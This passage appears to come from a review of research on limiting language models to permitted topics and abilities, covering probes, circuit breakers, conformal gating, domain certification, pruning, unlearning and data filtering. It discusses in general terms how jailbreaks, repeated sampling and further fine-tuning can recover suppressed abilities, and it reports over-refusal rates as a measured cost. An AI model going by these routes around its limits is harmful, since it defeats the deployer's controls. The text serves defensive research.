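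*Circuit breakers* change the model's internal states. Yunis and colleagues adapted the method, which other researchers had developed to stop dangerous output, to keep models on topic. Let h be the original model's internal state for a request and h′ the state after training. For in-scope requests the loss is ‖h − h′‖², the squared distance between the states, so training keeps them close. For out-of-scope requests it is max(0, cos(h, h′)). The cosine is 1 when the states point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so training turns the new state away from the old one. The total loss is α(t) times the in-scope loss plus β(t) times the out-of-scope loss, with weights that change during training.

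A model with circuit breakers often repeats the same fragment over and over instead of politely refusing a request, because its internal states no longer make sense for that request. The researchers counted such output as a refusal, but a deployer would have to detect it and show the customer a proper message.

The main comparison used Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, which was permitted six kinds of task, including summarising, writing dialogue and detecting abusive language. The out-of-scope training examples were mathematics problems and exercises in working out the output of a described function. The researchers then tested the model on out-of-scope requests of these two kinds and of new kinds, such as biology questions and a request for a lunch recipe.

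| Method | Quality of in-scope answers (0 to 1) | Over-refusal | Familiar out-of-scope requests rejected | Unfamiliar out-of-scope requests rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| Preference training | 0.21 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.25 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 0.46 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
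| Probe | – | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

The probe has no quality figure because it doesn't alter the model's answers. Quality is a rough measure, based on accuracy for some tasks and overlap with a reference answer for others. Many of the averages also combine very different results across tasks. The probe's over-refusal rate, for instance, averages 0.19 with a spread of 0.21.

Nearly every trained method handled the familiar kinds of request, so the unfamiliar kinds matter most when choosing between methods. The fine-tuned model rejected fewer unfamiliar requests than the same model with only a prompt. The probe rejected the most, but it also rejected almost one in five legitimate requests.

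How bad that is depends on how often users go off topic. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 requests to an assistant are out of scope and of an unfamiliar kind. At the rates in the table, the probe would catch about 45 of them but also refuse about 180 of the 950 legitimate requests, so four out of five of its refusals would be mistakes. The fine-tuned model would catch only 14, but it would refuse only about 10 legitimate requests. The fine-tuned model suits a shop that mainly wants to avoid paying to answer stray coding questions. The probe suits a deployer that could face serious consequences from a single off-topic answer and can send refused users to a person.

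### Why the rejected examples need variety

The fine-tuned model probably did poorly on unfamiliar requests because its training data included only two kinds of request to reject. That data fits the rule "answer only these six kinds of task", but it also fits the narrower rule "refuse mathematics and function exercises". A model that has learned the narrower rule will suggest a lunch recipe when asked.

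In the other half of the same experiment, Yunis and colleagues swapped the two groups, so that mathematics and function exercises became the permitted tasks and the model learned to reject the other six. Fine-tuning then rejected 52 per cent of unfamiliar requests, up from 28 per cent before the swap, while the prompt alone rejected 28 per cent, fewer than before. Because the permitted tasks changed too, the improvement in fine-tuning may not be due only to the greater variety of rejected requests. A separate experiment kept the permitted task and the total number of examples fixed and added more kinds of rejected request. Circuit breakers did relatively well when there was little variety, and fine-tuning improved substantially as variety increased.

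If a school trained its tutor to refuse only history essays, the tutor might learn to refuse essays but still answer questions about history. The school would do better to train it to refuse a few examples each of poems, recipes, computer code, medical questions and gossip. It should also include problems like the acid mixture among the permitted examples, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse anything that mentions chemistry.

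The variety of the examples matters more than their number. In the longer version that Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) published under the same title, most methods worked quite well with as few as 128 examples. They also tested a very narrow limit, in which the model had to summarise news and refuse to summarise anything else. The trained methods generally kept to this limit when the rejected examples included other kinds of summary. Without such examples, models given fine-tuning or preference training wrote other summaries too, while the probe and circuit breakers still mostly blocked them.

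The longer version also includes tests with hostile prompts, in which the system prompt and fine-tuning did poorly. Circuit breakers did better, and the probe was strong but refused too many legitimate requests. Yunis and colleagues found that fine-tuning and preference training mainly changed the models' internal states for the last part of a request, whereas circuit breakers changed them throughout. They suggest that the broader change leaves an attacker fewer gaps to exploit. They also say that no method was close to perfect.

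The researchers advise starting with fine-tuning or a probe, because circuit breakers are hard to set up. A small change in the length of training could change performance drastically, and the best layers to change differed between models. This advice is sensible if the deployer has varied examples, but fine-tuning on only two kinds of rejected request may restrict the model less effectively than the prompt did. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's other safeguards.

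Yunis and colleagues call system prompts inadequate, which is fair for the small models they tested but doesn't follow for every model. With only a system prompt, Claude Opus 4.1 refused 95 per cent of even the disguised questions in OffTopicEval. The two studies used different questions, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but the choice of model clearly matters a great deal. It also affects which methods a company can use, because probes and circuit breakers need access to the model's internal states, and a company that rents a closed model usually sees only its input and output text.

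### Checking requests before the model answers

A probe gives each request a score, and someone has to choose the score above which the assistant refuses. If this threshold is too low, the assistant refuses legitimate requests, and if it is too high, the assistant answers off-topic ones. *SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) sets the threshold in a way that limits over-refusal.

The method first finds the layer of the model where in-scope and out-of-scope requests are easiest to tell apart, which is often not the last one. It then gives each request x the score S(x) = σ(w·z + b), where z is the internal state at that layer after the model has read the request, and w and b are learned from examples. A score near 1 means the request looks out of scope.

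To set the threshold, the deployer scores a batch of in-scope requests that were not used in training. If the deployer is willing to refuse 5 per cent of legitimate requests, it sets the threshold so that about 95 per cent of these scores fall below it. The system then rejects any later request that scores above the threshold, before the model starts to write. This is a form of *conformal calibration*, which uses a sample of known cases to control how often a rule makes a certain kind of mistake.

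The chance of refusing a new in-scope request is at most ε + 1/(M + 1), where ε is the target rate and M is the number of requests in the calibration batch. A school that calibrated its tutor on 199 mathematics questions with a target of 5 per cent would have a bound of 0.05 + 1/200, or 5.5 per cent. The bound holds only if future questions come from the same mix as the batch, and it does not limit how many out-of-scope requests get through.

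In tests on five sets of requests, the system wrongly rejected between 1.1 and 8.6 per cent of in-scope requests, against a target of 5 per cent. The bound applies to the average over many possible calibration batches, so the rate for a single batch can exceed the target. The system caught every out-of-scope request in four of the sets and 94 per cent in the fifth, a set of questions to a bank. It added about 1.5 per cent to the time the model took to process a request.

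The system did much worse when the permitted and forbidden topics were closely related. In another test, Li and colleagues divided banking questions into 38 permitted topics and 39 forbidden ones. The system rejected only 4 per cent of the forbidden questions, about the same share as if they had been permitted. By contrast, it rejected 94 per cent of banking questions sent to a travel assistant. A deployer could use a gate like this to stop a travel assistant from answering banking questions, but shouldn't expect it to separate questions about lost cards from questions about stolen ones.

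The choice of out-of-scope training examples mattered here too. In one test, the system trained on one collection of out-of-scope text and rejected only 40 per cent of a different collection. In another test of this kind it rejected everything, so a deployer can't assume either result.

SCOPE also keeps a running score to detect changes in the overall mix of requests. The score starts at 1. With the study's settings, each rejection multiplies it by about 6 and each acceptance by about 0.74, and SCOPE raises an alarm when the score reaches 100. Three rejections in a row at the start are enough, since 6 × 6 × 6 = 216. If requests still come from the mix used for calibration, the chance of ever getting a false alarm is at most 1 per cent. A deployer could use the alarm to detect that people have started using a shopping assistant for something else, but it doesn't improve the decision about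 any single request.

The team also had a language model reword 500 permitted banking questions without changing their meaning. The system rejected 13 per cent of them, well above its 5 per cent target, because the reworded questions did not come from the same mix as the calibration batch. A different kind of detector, which measures how far a request lies from the usual ones, rejected nearly all of them. It was responding to unusual wording, so a bank that relied on it would turn away customers who phrased ordinary questions in unfamiliar ways.

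## Can a topic limit be guaranteed?

A benchmark can test an assistant only on requests someone thought to include, so even a 99 per cent refusal rate doesn't rule out a new wording that gets past the limit every time. In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) looked for a limit they could prove for every possible prompt, which they call *domain certification*.

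Let M(y | x) be the probability that a system M answers the prompt x with the exact text y. The system has a certificate for y at level ε if M(y | x) ≤ ε for every prompt x, including prompts designed by an attacker. It has a *domain certificate* at level ε if this holds for every text y in F, the set of forbidden answers. The deployer chooses what goes into F. Emde and colleagues suggest including anything that could do harm or that people would want to extract. For a medical assistant, F would include advice on tax fraud and perhaps love poems, which are harmless but cost money to generate. F does not need to include meaningless strings of words.

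### How VALID works

Their method, VALID, uses two language models. One is a capable general model, L. The other is a small *guide* model, G, which developers train from scratch on text from the permitted subject and nothing else. The guide for a mathematics tutor would have read only school mathematics. The system handles each prompt as follows:

1. L reads the prompt x and writes a complete answer y, which is N tokens long. L(y | x) is the probability that L writes exactly this answer.
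2. G reads the answer without the prompt and gives it a probability, G(y).
3. The system computes log₂(L(y | x) / G(y)). If the result is at most kN, where k is a threshold that the deployer sets, the user gets the answer.
4. If the result is higher, the system discards the answer and L tries again. After T failures, the system abstains.

With k = 3, an answer passes if L's probability for it is, on average, at most 2³ = 8 times G's per token. The threshold grows with N because the gap between the two models adds up with each token.

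Suppose L writes a 20-token answer and assigns each token a probability of 0.1, with k = 3 and T = 1. The threshold is 3 × 20 = 60. If the answer is about mathematics, G might assign each token 0.05. The ratio is 2 per token, the logarithm for the whole answer is 20, and the answer passes. If the answer is a recipe, G might assign each token 0.01. The ratio is 10 per token, the logarithm is about 66, and the system rejects the answer.

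The certificate is the bound

M(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y).

For the recipe, this is 2⁶⁰ × 1 × 0.01²⁰, or about 10⁻²².

The proof has two cases. If the test rejects y for a given prompt, the system gives that answer with probability zero. If the test accepts y, then L(y | x), the chance that L writes y in any one attempt, is at most 2^(kN) · G(y). With up to T attempts, the chance is at most T · 2^(kN) · G(y). This bound doesn't depend on the prompt, because G doesn't take it as input, so an attacker can't raise the bound even with a prompt that makes L more likely to write y.

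If a jailbreak prompt makes L almost certain to write the recipe, the ratio rises to about 100 per token and the logarithm to about 133, so the system rejects the recipe by a wider margin than before. The recipe can pass only if the prompt gives L less than a 10⁻²² chance of writing it.

### What the guarantee costs

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on three subjects. For Shakespeare's plays and computing news, L was a fine-tuned model with 2 billion parameters, and the guides had 34 million and 109 million. For medical questions, L was Llama-3 8B, and the guide had 184 million parameters and was trained on about 200,000 questions and answers from medical research. The forbidden texts included film reviews, an old Bible and answers to general-knowledge questions.

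They set k so that the system wrongly rejected 10 per cent of in-domain answers. With this setting, 95 per cent of the forbidden test answers in all three subjects had a bound below 10⁻¹⁰. For the median forbidden answer in the medical test, the bound was about 10²⁴ times lower than the probability that L gave that answer after an ordinary prompt.

A domain certificate is only as strong as its bound on the worst answer in the set, and that bound was much weaker. In the medical test, a certificate at 10⁻⁵ meant rejecting 15 per cent of legitimate answers. The team also measured how certificates affected scores on PubMedQA, a set of research questions that a model answers with yes, no or maybe. A question counted as correct only if L chose the right option and the system also accepted the longer reference answer. The score fell from 73.4 per cent without a certificate to 66.7 per cent at 10⁻⁵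 and 47.7 per cent at 10⁻¹⁰.

Results were worse on medical and biological questions from MMLU, the collection of exam questions that OffTopicEval also draws on. The score was 37.1 per cent even at ε = 1, which guarantees nothing because no probability exceeds 1. The guide was trained on research papers and often classed exam answers as non-medical. A guide trained on textbooks could likewise class a school tutor's explanations to twelve-year-olds as off-topic.

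Allowing five attempts instead of one roughly halved the false rejections over much of the range tested, and it multiplies the bound by only five. But each attempt takes time, and the user can't see any of the answer until the system has checked all of it. The deployer also needs the probability L assigned to each token, which may rule out using a closed model.

Letting a small specialist answer the questions instead of L would be simpler, but a small model trained only on the permitted task did worse than the general model in a test. On an artificial task of sorting and altering characters, it produced valid output 60 to 67 per cent of the time, compared with 91 to 93 per cent for the general model. VALID's guide only has to recognise the subject, which is easier than answering questions about it.

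### Can a deployer promise one failure a year?

Emde and colleagues describe a company that handles 10 requests per second and can tolerate one forbidden answer per year. They advise it to seek a certificate that limits the probability of a given forbidden answer to about 10⁻⁹ per request. At about 315 million requests a year, the company would then expect that answer at most about once every three years.

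The calculation works for one exact text. If the company has a list of 1,000 forbidden answers, each with a limit of 10⁻⁹, the certificate allows a total probability of 10⁻⁶ per request, or about 315 forbidden answers a year. The list also leaves out nearly everything the system could say. An off-topic answer with 30 places where either of two words would do has more than a billion versions (2³⁰). If each may appear with a probability of up to 10⁻⁹, the certificate doesn't rule out the system giving one of them every time.

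According to the paper, adding up the bounds over all forbidden answers is impractical because there are too many to list and the set has no precise description. The paper instead uses the worst answer in a finite test set. This is reasonable for comparing systems, but it can't guarantee at most one off-topic answer a year.

The same proof also bounds the total probability of all forbidden answers of length N. The bound is 2^(kN) · T times the total probability that G assigns to them. With N = 20 tokens, k = 3 and T = 1, the multiplier is about 10¹⁸, so the bound is useful only if G's total is below about 10⁻¹⁸. No deployer could confirm a probability that small by sampling from G.

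The level that VALID reached with a moderate trade-off is also far above 10⁻⁹. At 10⁻⁵, the company's certificate would allow any one forbidden answer up to about 3,150 times a year. These figures are upper limits, and the real rate may be much lower. At its best setting in the medical test, VALID rejected 99 per cent of forbidden answers and only 1 per cent of legitimate ones, so it is a good filter even where the certificate is weak.

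Other researchers bound the total probability of unsafe output, but their guarantees don't hold for every prompt. *C-SafeGen* (2026) computes a high-confidence upper limit on the chance of any unsafe output under given settings, and relies on another model to decide what is unsafe. The certificate in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) applies to one fixed combination of model, settings, system prompt and mix of user prompts. That mix can include jailbreaks, but if users start sending different ones, someone has to recompute the certificate.

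Even for a single prompt, the total probability of a harmful output is hard to determine. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an exact calculation is impossible in general because the number of possible outputs grows exponentially with their length. Random sampling usually can't establish that the risk is above zero, because harmful outputs are so rare in models trained to avoid them. *Lumos* (2025) bounded the probability of a safe answer to prompts combined with jailbreaks. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the median lower bound was 0.57 and the median upper bound was 1, a range too wide to give a deployer much assurance.

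### On-topic answers can still be wrong

The proof is possible because the guide doesn't see the prompt, but this also prevents the guide from checking whether an answer fits the question. In Emde and colleagues' example of a tax assistant, "Once a year" is a good answer to a question about filing a tax report, but the guide may also accept it as an answer to "How often should I shower?" A pupil could ask the mathematics tutor for the date of the Battle of Hastings, and "1066" would pass as the answer to a sum. Short answers also have weaker bounds, and the medical tests left out answers under ten tokens. The researchers suggest training L to repeat the subject of the question in its answer, which would help with honest users.

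A domain certificate doesn't guarantee that answers are true or safe either. A small guide may not be able to tell a correct medical statement from its opposite, because both use the same vocabulary. An assistant that recommends ten times the right dose is still within a medical topic limit. False answers within the permitted subject are a particular concern for assistants that answer from documents.

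### A better guide

VALID's guide model is trained from scratch on a narrow collection of text. In *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) replaced it with an existing Llama model of 1 billion parameters, in a method they call PRISM. An ordinary pretrained model gives recipes as high a probability as medical advice, so they adapted the model to medicine by fine-tuning it on 20,000 medical answers and 20,000 answers on other subjects.

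They tried four kinds of training. The simplest, *gradient ascent*, minimises −E_T[log G(y)] + E_F[log G(y)], where E_T is the average over medical answers and E_F the average over the others. The loss falls as G gives medical answers more probability and other answers less. Two others, negative preference optimization (NPO) and direct preference optimization (DPO), also keep the guide close to the original model. The fourth turns the guide into a classifier that gives each answer a single score for how medical it looks.

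The table compares these guides with VALID's original guide. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of off-topic answers that the system catches with the share of its rejections that are correct. The F1 results come from real chatbot conversations of a kind that was not in the guides' training data. The other columns give accuracy on PubMedQA at two certificate levels. Without a certificate, the model scored 72.5 per cent.

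| Guide | F1 on unseen conversations | Accuracy at 10⁻⁵ (%) | Accuracy at 10⁻¹⁰ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VALID | 0.916 | 31.8 | 0.4 |
| PRISM, gradient ascent | 0.982 | 65.5 | 45.1 |
| PRISM, NPO | 0.971 | 32.3 | 14.3 |
| PRISM, DPO | 0.959 | 28.5 | 13.2 |
| PRISM, classifier | 0.994 | 72.4 | 72.4 |

VALID's accuracy here is far below the 66.7 and 47.7 per cent originally reported. Zhang and colleagues used VALID's published guide and don't explain the difference. They may have used a different set of forbidden answers, since a single answer to which the guide assigns a high probability can require a much stricter threshold. On the unseen conversations, VALID had to reject more than half of legitimate medical answers to get any certificate below 1. A certificate level therefore means little unless the deployer knows which forbidden answers it covers.

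In one test, VALID caught 86 per cent of 100 mathematics problems written as medical stories. The PRISM paper is too harsh in saying that these problems easily tricked VALID. VALID's F1 was 0.48 mainly because it also rejected 17 per cent of medical answers, and the figures are consistent with a test that had ten times as many medical answers as problems. Some of the problems were dosage calculations, which a real medical assistant might well have to answer.

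The classifier's near-perfect results also call for some caution. It wrongly rejected only 0.1 per cent of the medical answers in the original dataset, but 8.6 per cent of those that Llama wrote. The second figure matters more to a deployer, because all of an assistant's answers come from a model. On the Llama-written answers, gradient ascent did better overall, with an F1 of 0.972 against the classifier's 0.950.

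Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the guides could detect convincing medical falsehoods. The classifier did best, ranking a false answer as more suspicious than a genuine one about 92 per cent of the time, against 80 per cent for VALID. But Llama had written the false explanations, and the classifier's off-topic training examples included text from Llama models, so it may have learned to detect Llama's style as well as the errors.

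### Does the classifier have the same guarantee?

Zhang and colleagues repeat VALID's bound but don't prove it separately for the classifier or explain how the classifier's score enters the ratio. The original proof can be adapted because it requires only that G(y) be a fixed positive number for each answer, computed without seeing the prompt, and not that it be a probability. If the system converts the classifier's score into such a number and uses it in both the test and the bound, the certificate for a single answer still holds.

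The classifier can't support the bound on all forbidden answers together, even in theory. A language model's probabilities for all possible texts add up to 1, so it can't give a high probability to many forbidden answers. A classifier's scores don't have to add up to 1, so it could give a billion forbidden answers the same high score.

A certificate for a single answer is also easier to get than it sounds. Any filter that reads only the answer and always treats the same text the same way provides one for every text it rejects, because the system then has zero probability of producing that text, whatever the prompt. Even a list of banned words does this. The classifier was equally accurate at 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻¹⁰, probably because it separated the test answers so clearly. For a forbidden answer outside the test set, the deployer still has to trust that the classifier has learned the limits of the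 subject.

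## Can unneeded abilities be removed from the model itself?

A domain certificate limits which answers reach the user, but the general model behind it keeps all its abilities. If the filter fails, or if someone gets a copy of the model without the filter, those abilities are available again. An ability limit is meant to remove the unneeded abilities from the model itself.

### Declining a task and being unable to do it

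Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, ran an experiment that separates refusing a task from being unable to do it. They trained Pythia-1B, a small open-weight model, to judge whether a string of brackets is balanced, as [()] is and [(]) is not. When they told it to refuse and write a poem about the moon instead, its accuracy fell to about the level of guessing. But a probe that read the model's internal states during these refusals could still recover the right answer almost as accurately as the model had given it before. The model was still doing the calculation but not reporting the result. When the researchers cut the model's internal calculations down to a small fraction, the probe's accuracy also fell to about the level of guessing, and the model could no longer do the task.

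The difference matters most when someone is determined enough to keep trying. If a model that usually declines gives the forbidden answer with probability p on each attempt, the chance of getting it at least once in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a thousand, someone who tries a thousand times has about a 63 per cent chance of getting the answer at least once.

Someone with a copy of the model can also train it further on the forbidden subject. Researchers do this to test whether an ability is gone. Any model can learn a subject from enough examples, so the restricted model should be compared with one that never learned it. If the restricted model learns much faster, the ability was still there in some form.

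### Training only on the narrow job

Avoiding unneeded abilities by never teaching them can fail, as it does on an artificial task in *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025). Each input is a row of 64 zeros and ones, plus four switches. Each switch has its own group of four digits. If one switch is on, the network has to determine whether that group contains an odd or an even number of ones. If all four are on, it has to do the same for all 16 digits together.

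The researchers trained 40 small networks on a mixture of the four simple tasks and the combined one. Of these, 27 learned the combined task within 2 billion examples, and most of those needed only 200 million. The researchers trained another 40 on the combined task alone, and none learned it within 2 billion examples.

The likely reason is that a network that can already handle each group only has to combine four results. If three groups are odd and one is even, the total is odd. Without the simple tasks, the network has to find all 16 relevant digits at once. Using only 15 of them gives answers no better than guessing, so training provides almost no signal that the network is close. Networks with two hidden layers, which can handle the groups in one layer and combine them in the next, also learned faster than networks with one. Only 19 of 40 single-layer networks learned the combined task,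 and making that layer wider didn't help.

Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and point out that self-driving cars work without training on a broad collection of text. A mathematics tutor, though, probably depends on simpler skills from outside mathematics, because it has to understand a word problem about trains before it can solve it. That is a reason to train it on ordinary prose, but not on virology.

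### Cutting parts out of a trained model

If broad training is necessary, a developer could train a general model first and then remove what the job doesn't need. *Pruning* deletes parts of a trained network, such as individual *neurons*, the small calculating units in each layer. Michaud and colleagues score each neuron by how much switching it off changes the loss on the wanted task, |L − L′|, where L is the loss with the neuron on and L′ the loss with it off. They then delete the lowest-scoring neurons.

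This would work perfectly if every skill had its own neurons. The researchers tested it on networks that had learned two unrelated combined tasks, trying to keep one and remove the other. They pruned as much as they could while still being able to restore the wanted task to 98 per cent accuracy with a little further training. The same amount of training often restored part of the unwanted task too, because both tasks used some of the same neurons. The overlap varied a lot, even between networks that differed only in their random starting values.

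They got a cleaner separation by training the network on the wanted task with a penalty before pruning. The new loss is L + λR, where R adds up the size of each neuron's weights:

R = Σ_g √(Σ_{i∈g} θᵢ²)

Here g is a neuron, the θᵢ are its weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty applies to every neuron, so training shrinks the ones that don't help with the wanted task towards zero. After this training, the researchers could prune more of the model, and they couldn't recover its ability to do the unwanted task at any level of pruning.

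They also compared pruning with *distillation*, which trains a new "student" network to reproduce the outputs of an existing "teacher". Pruning needed fewer examples to produce a network of a given size that could recognise handwritten even digits with at least 97 per cent accuracy. It was also the only approach that consistently worked with fewer than 25 neurons. The starting network had two layers of 1,200 neurons.

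The result was similar for language models specialised in Python. Pruning Llama-3.2-1B and retraining it on Python files took much less data than distilling a new model from an 8-billion-parameter teacher or training one from scratch. The comparison leaves out the enormous amount of text Llama was already trained on, but leaving it out is reasonable for a company that can download Llama for free.

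Surprisingly, it hardly mattered which parts they removed. In one comparison, they deleted half the neurons and a fifth of the channels that carry information between layers. When the carefully pruned model had returned to the original's loss of about 1.3, a model missing the same number of parts, chosen at random, had a loss of 1.301. So Llama doesn't seem to have a separate set of neurons for Python, or at least this scoring method doesn't find them.

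The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test what else the pruned digit and Python models could still do, which is the biggest gap for safety. A pruned coding assistant is smaller and cheaper, but these experiments give no evidence that it has lost its knowledge of chemistry.

Michaud and colleagues also ask whether a general model is a large collection of separate skills or gets its ability mostly from one general method. If the skills are separate, it should be possible to copy a few of them into a small model, but if the ability comes mostly from one method, a narrow model as good as the general one may be hard to make. The overlap between skills in their experiments doesn't show which is true, because separate skills can share neurons.

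### Unlearning, and why it often doesn't last

*Unlearning* trains a model to lose a particular ability without removing any part of the network. The developer collects a *forget set*, with examples of what the model should lose, and a *retain set*, with examples of what it should keep. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tested three versions. The first minimises −L_forget + L_retain, where L is the model's loss on each set, which makes the model worse on the forget set and keeps it good on the retain set. The second trains the model to give all possible next tokens equal probability when it sees forget-set text. The third pushes the model's internal states for such text in a random direction.

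These methods look very effective at first. In a small model trained on arithmetic, the even-spreading method cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 87 to about 1 per cent, but it also cut accuracy on addition and subtraction from 87.5 to 79.5 per cent. That side effect is a concern for removing knowledge of attacks from a coding assistant, where the unwanted skill is even closer to the wanted one.

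But a short period of further training brought the lost skills back. To find out why, Lee and colleagues trained one model on English alone and another on English and Korean. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost identical on both English and Korean text, which is the best result unlearning can achieve when judged by outputs. When they then trained both models on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only one. A third model, which had started from random weights and been trained to imitate the same English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as that model did. This showed that the Korean had survived in the bilingual model's original weights, even though tests of its outputs could not detect it.

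Their remedy is to replace the weights, in three steps:

1. Suppress the unwanted ability with ordinary unlearning.
2. Make a copy and damage it, replacing its weights θ with (1 − α)θ + αβN, where N is random noise and β scales the noise. At α = 0 the copy is unchanged, and at α = 1 nothing of the old weights is left.
3. Train the damaged copy to imitate the suppressed model until it regains at least 95 per cent of that model's performance on the wanted tasks, or has gone through the training data once.

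The training in the last step restores only the abilities that appear in the suppressed model's outputs, which no longer include the unwanted one. Damaging the model more makes the unwanted ability harder to bring back, but the repair then takes more training.

At its strongest setting, the method matched a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It used 60 to 80 per cent as much computing and needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the training data. During the 500 steps of retraining, models with ordinary unlearning quickly regained the lost skill. The repaired copies could still relearn it, but about as slowly as a model that had never had it.

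The evidence is weaker for a realistic model. Lee and colleagues applied the method to Google's Gemma-2-2B, using WMDP, a set of questions that serves as a proxy for dangerous knowledge of biology and hacking. The knowledge became harder to bring back, but the model's score on the general exam questions in MMLU fell by 4.88 per cent, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers attribute this to a short repair stage, which used only 0.015 per cent as much text as Gemma's original training. That explanation is plausible, but it still needs to be tested with a longer repair stage.

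Pruning beat distillation in one study and distillation did very well in the other, but the two studies measured different things. Michaud's group measured how efficiently a small model can keep the wanted skill, and Lee's measured how hard it is to get the unwanted one back. A pruned model keeps some of its original weights, so it may well relearn the removed skills more easily. Distillation looks like the better choice if safety is the aim. Many developers already distil large models into small ones to save money, and adding an unlearning step beforehand would cost them little extra.

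### Turning abilities down for one deployment

Unlearning changes the model for everyone. A company that serves both a school and a chemistry laboratory might prefer to run a single model and reduce its chemistry abilities only for the school. Rauba and colleagues propose *least-privilege language models* for this purpose, which apply the security rule of the same name inside the model.

Much of the work in a language model consists of multiplying lists of numbers by large tables of weights, or matrices. The *rank* of a matrix is the number of independent directions its output can take. Rauba's group rewrite a matrix W as a sum of simple pieces and keep only the first g of them:

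W(g) = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + b_g a_g

Each b is a column of numbers and each a is a row. Lowering g removes pieces from the end of the sum, which leaves the layer with fewer possible outputs until g is raised and the pieces are restored. Lowering g in an ordinary model ruins the text it produces, so the researchers first fine-tune the pieces. In every step, they train the model at full rank and at one randomly chosen lower rank.

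To suppress chosen subjects, the researchers searched Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, for a few places where a lower rank would hurt those subjects and spare others. The search rewarded high scores on the subjects to keep and low scores on the ones to lose, and it heavily penalized any drop of more than one percentage point in a subject to keep. It found one combination that lowered chemistry scores and another that lowered both chemistry and biology scores. Scores in the remaining subjects, such as mathematics, physics and computer science, largely held up.

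These results come from exam questions put to a model with half a billion parameters, which is too little to support Rauba and colleagues' claim of overwhelming evidence that selective control is feasible. Their probe experiment is the best evidence that low rank removes an ability instead of hiding it, but it used the bracket task, so it doesn't show that the chemistry knowledge was inaccessible.

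They are more careful elsewhere, writing that there is "no reason to believe a single rank corresponds to a particular semantic capability". In their own tests, Llama-3.2-1B still scored 96 to 98 per cent on three simple tasks, including the brackets, after they cut its rank from 2,048 to 128. A deployer therefore has to search for a setting and test it, one subject at a time, rather than pick a low rank and assume that a particular ability has gone.

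The paper is also inconsistent about whether attacks can recover a suppressed ability. According to one passage, repeated prompting can't do so unless the system raises the rank, but according to another, clever prompting or further training might. Until someone tests this, it is safer to assume that they might. The limit also protects only a model that the company runs on its own machines, because the full set of weights is still there.

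Someone also has to decide when to raise the rank. The automatic rules in the study start with a low rank and raise it when the model is uncertain about its answer. This keeps the average rank low but requires running the model again on uncertain questions. The rules also don't check whether the person is allowed to have the answer. Because uncertainty measures how hard a question is, a difficult question about a pathogen would get more of the model's ability than an easy one. A school would need a maximum rank that no request could raise.

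### Leaving the knowledge out of training

A developer can also remove a subject from the training text before the model learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed biology that could help with weapons. They checked each document against a list of technical terms and flagged those that contained two or more. More than 90 per cent of documents passed this check. A small classifier could then read the rest and decide which to discard, using less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the main collection.

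Researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove material on dangerous subjects. The filtered models did no better than chance on those subjects when a test made them score each possible answer separately, which prevented them from finding the right one by comparing the options. They showed no apparent loss of general knowledge.

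The filtered models also resisted attempts to put the knowledge back. They still held up after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas several hundred steps or fewer usually undo other safeguards. Harmless further training on Wikipedia articles had no effect on the filtering, though it quickly weakened the circuit breakers the team used for comparison. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. They think a shortage of good training material on dangerous subjects may hold attackers back more than the cost of computing.

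Filtering training data seems to work for removing knowledge, but not for removing tendencies such as rudeness. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to provoke into toxic replies afterwards. O'Brien's team suspects that precise facts come from a small number of documents, while such tendencies can arise without any particular fact. If that's right, filtering is suitable for removing the weapons-related biology that none of the three assistants needs, but it won't stop a tutor from engaging in romantic role-play.

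### When a document brings the knowledge back

A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when given the summary. Adding circuit breakers made the models much worse at using it, but no defence in the study withstood further training combined with a supplied passage.

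This is a serious limitation for an assistant that retrieves documents, because retrieval is meant to give the model knowledge it lacks. The assistant can use anything in its collection, including material on subjects that the developer filtered out. This hardly matters if the collection is a company handbook, but if the assistant can search the open web, the filtering may achieve very little. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of safety methods, also raises this problem. A deployer whose assistant searches the web also needs to limit which documents it can access.

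How much harm a retrieved passage does is debatable. O'Brien's group note that someone who can find the document has little need for the model. Rauba's group think the main danger is that a model can explain technical material step by step to people who lack the training to follow it on their own. Clear instructions are dangerous with or without a model, but I expect the model to matter more for a dense research paper, where the explanation could be most of the help.

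The same weakness has a good use. A vaccine company could connect a model that lacks knowledge of dangerous biology to a collection of documents on the subject, and use ordinary software to let only authorised staff search it. The model could then help those staff with the subject, while everyone else would get a model that doesn't know it.

### Larger models and real products

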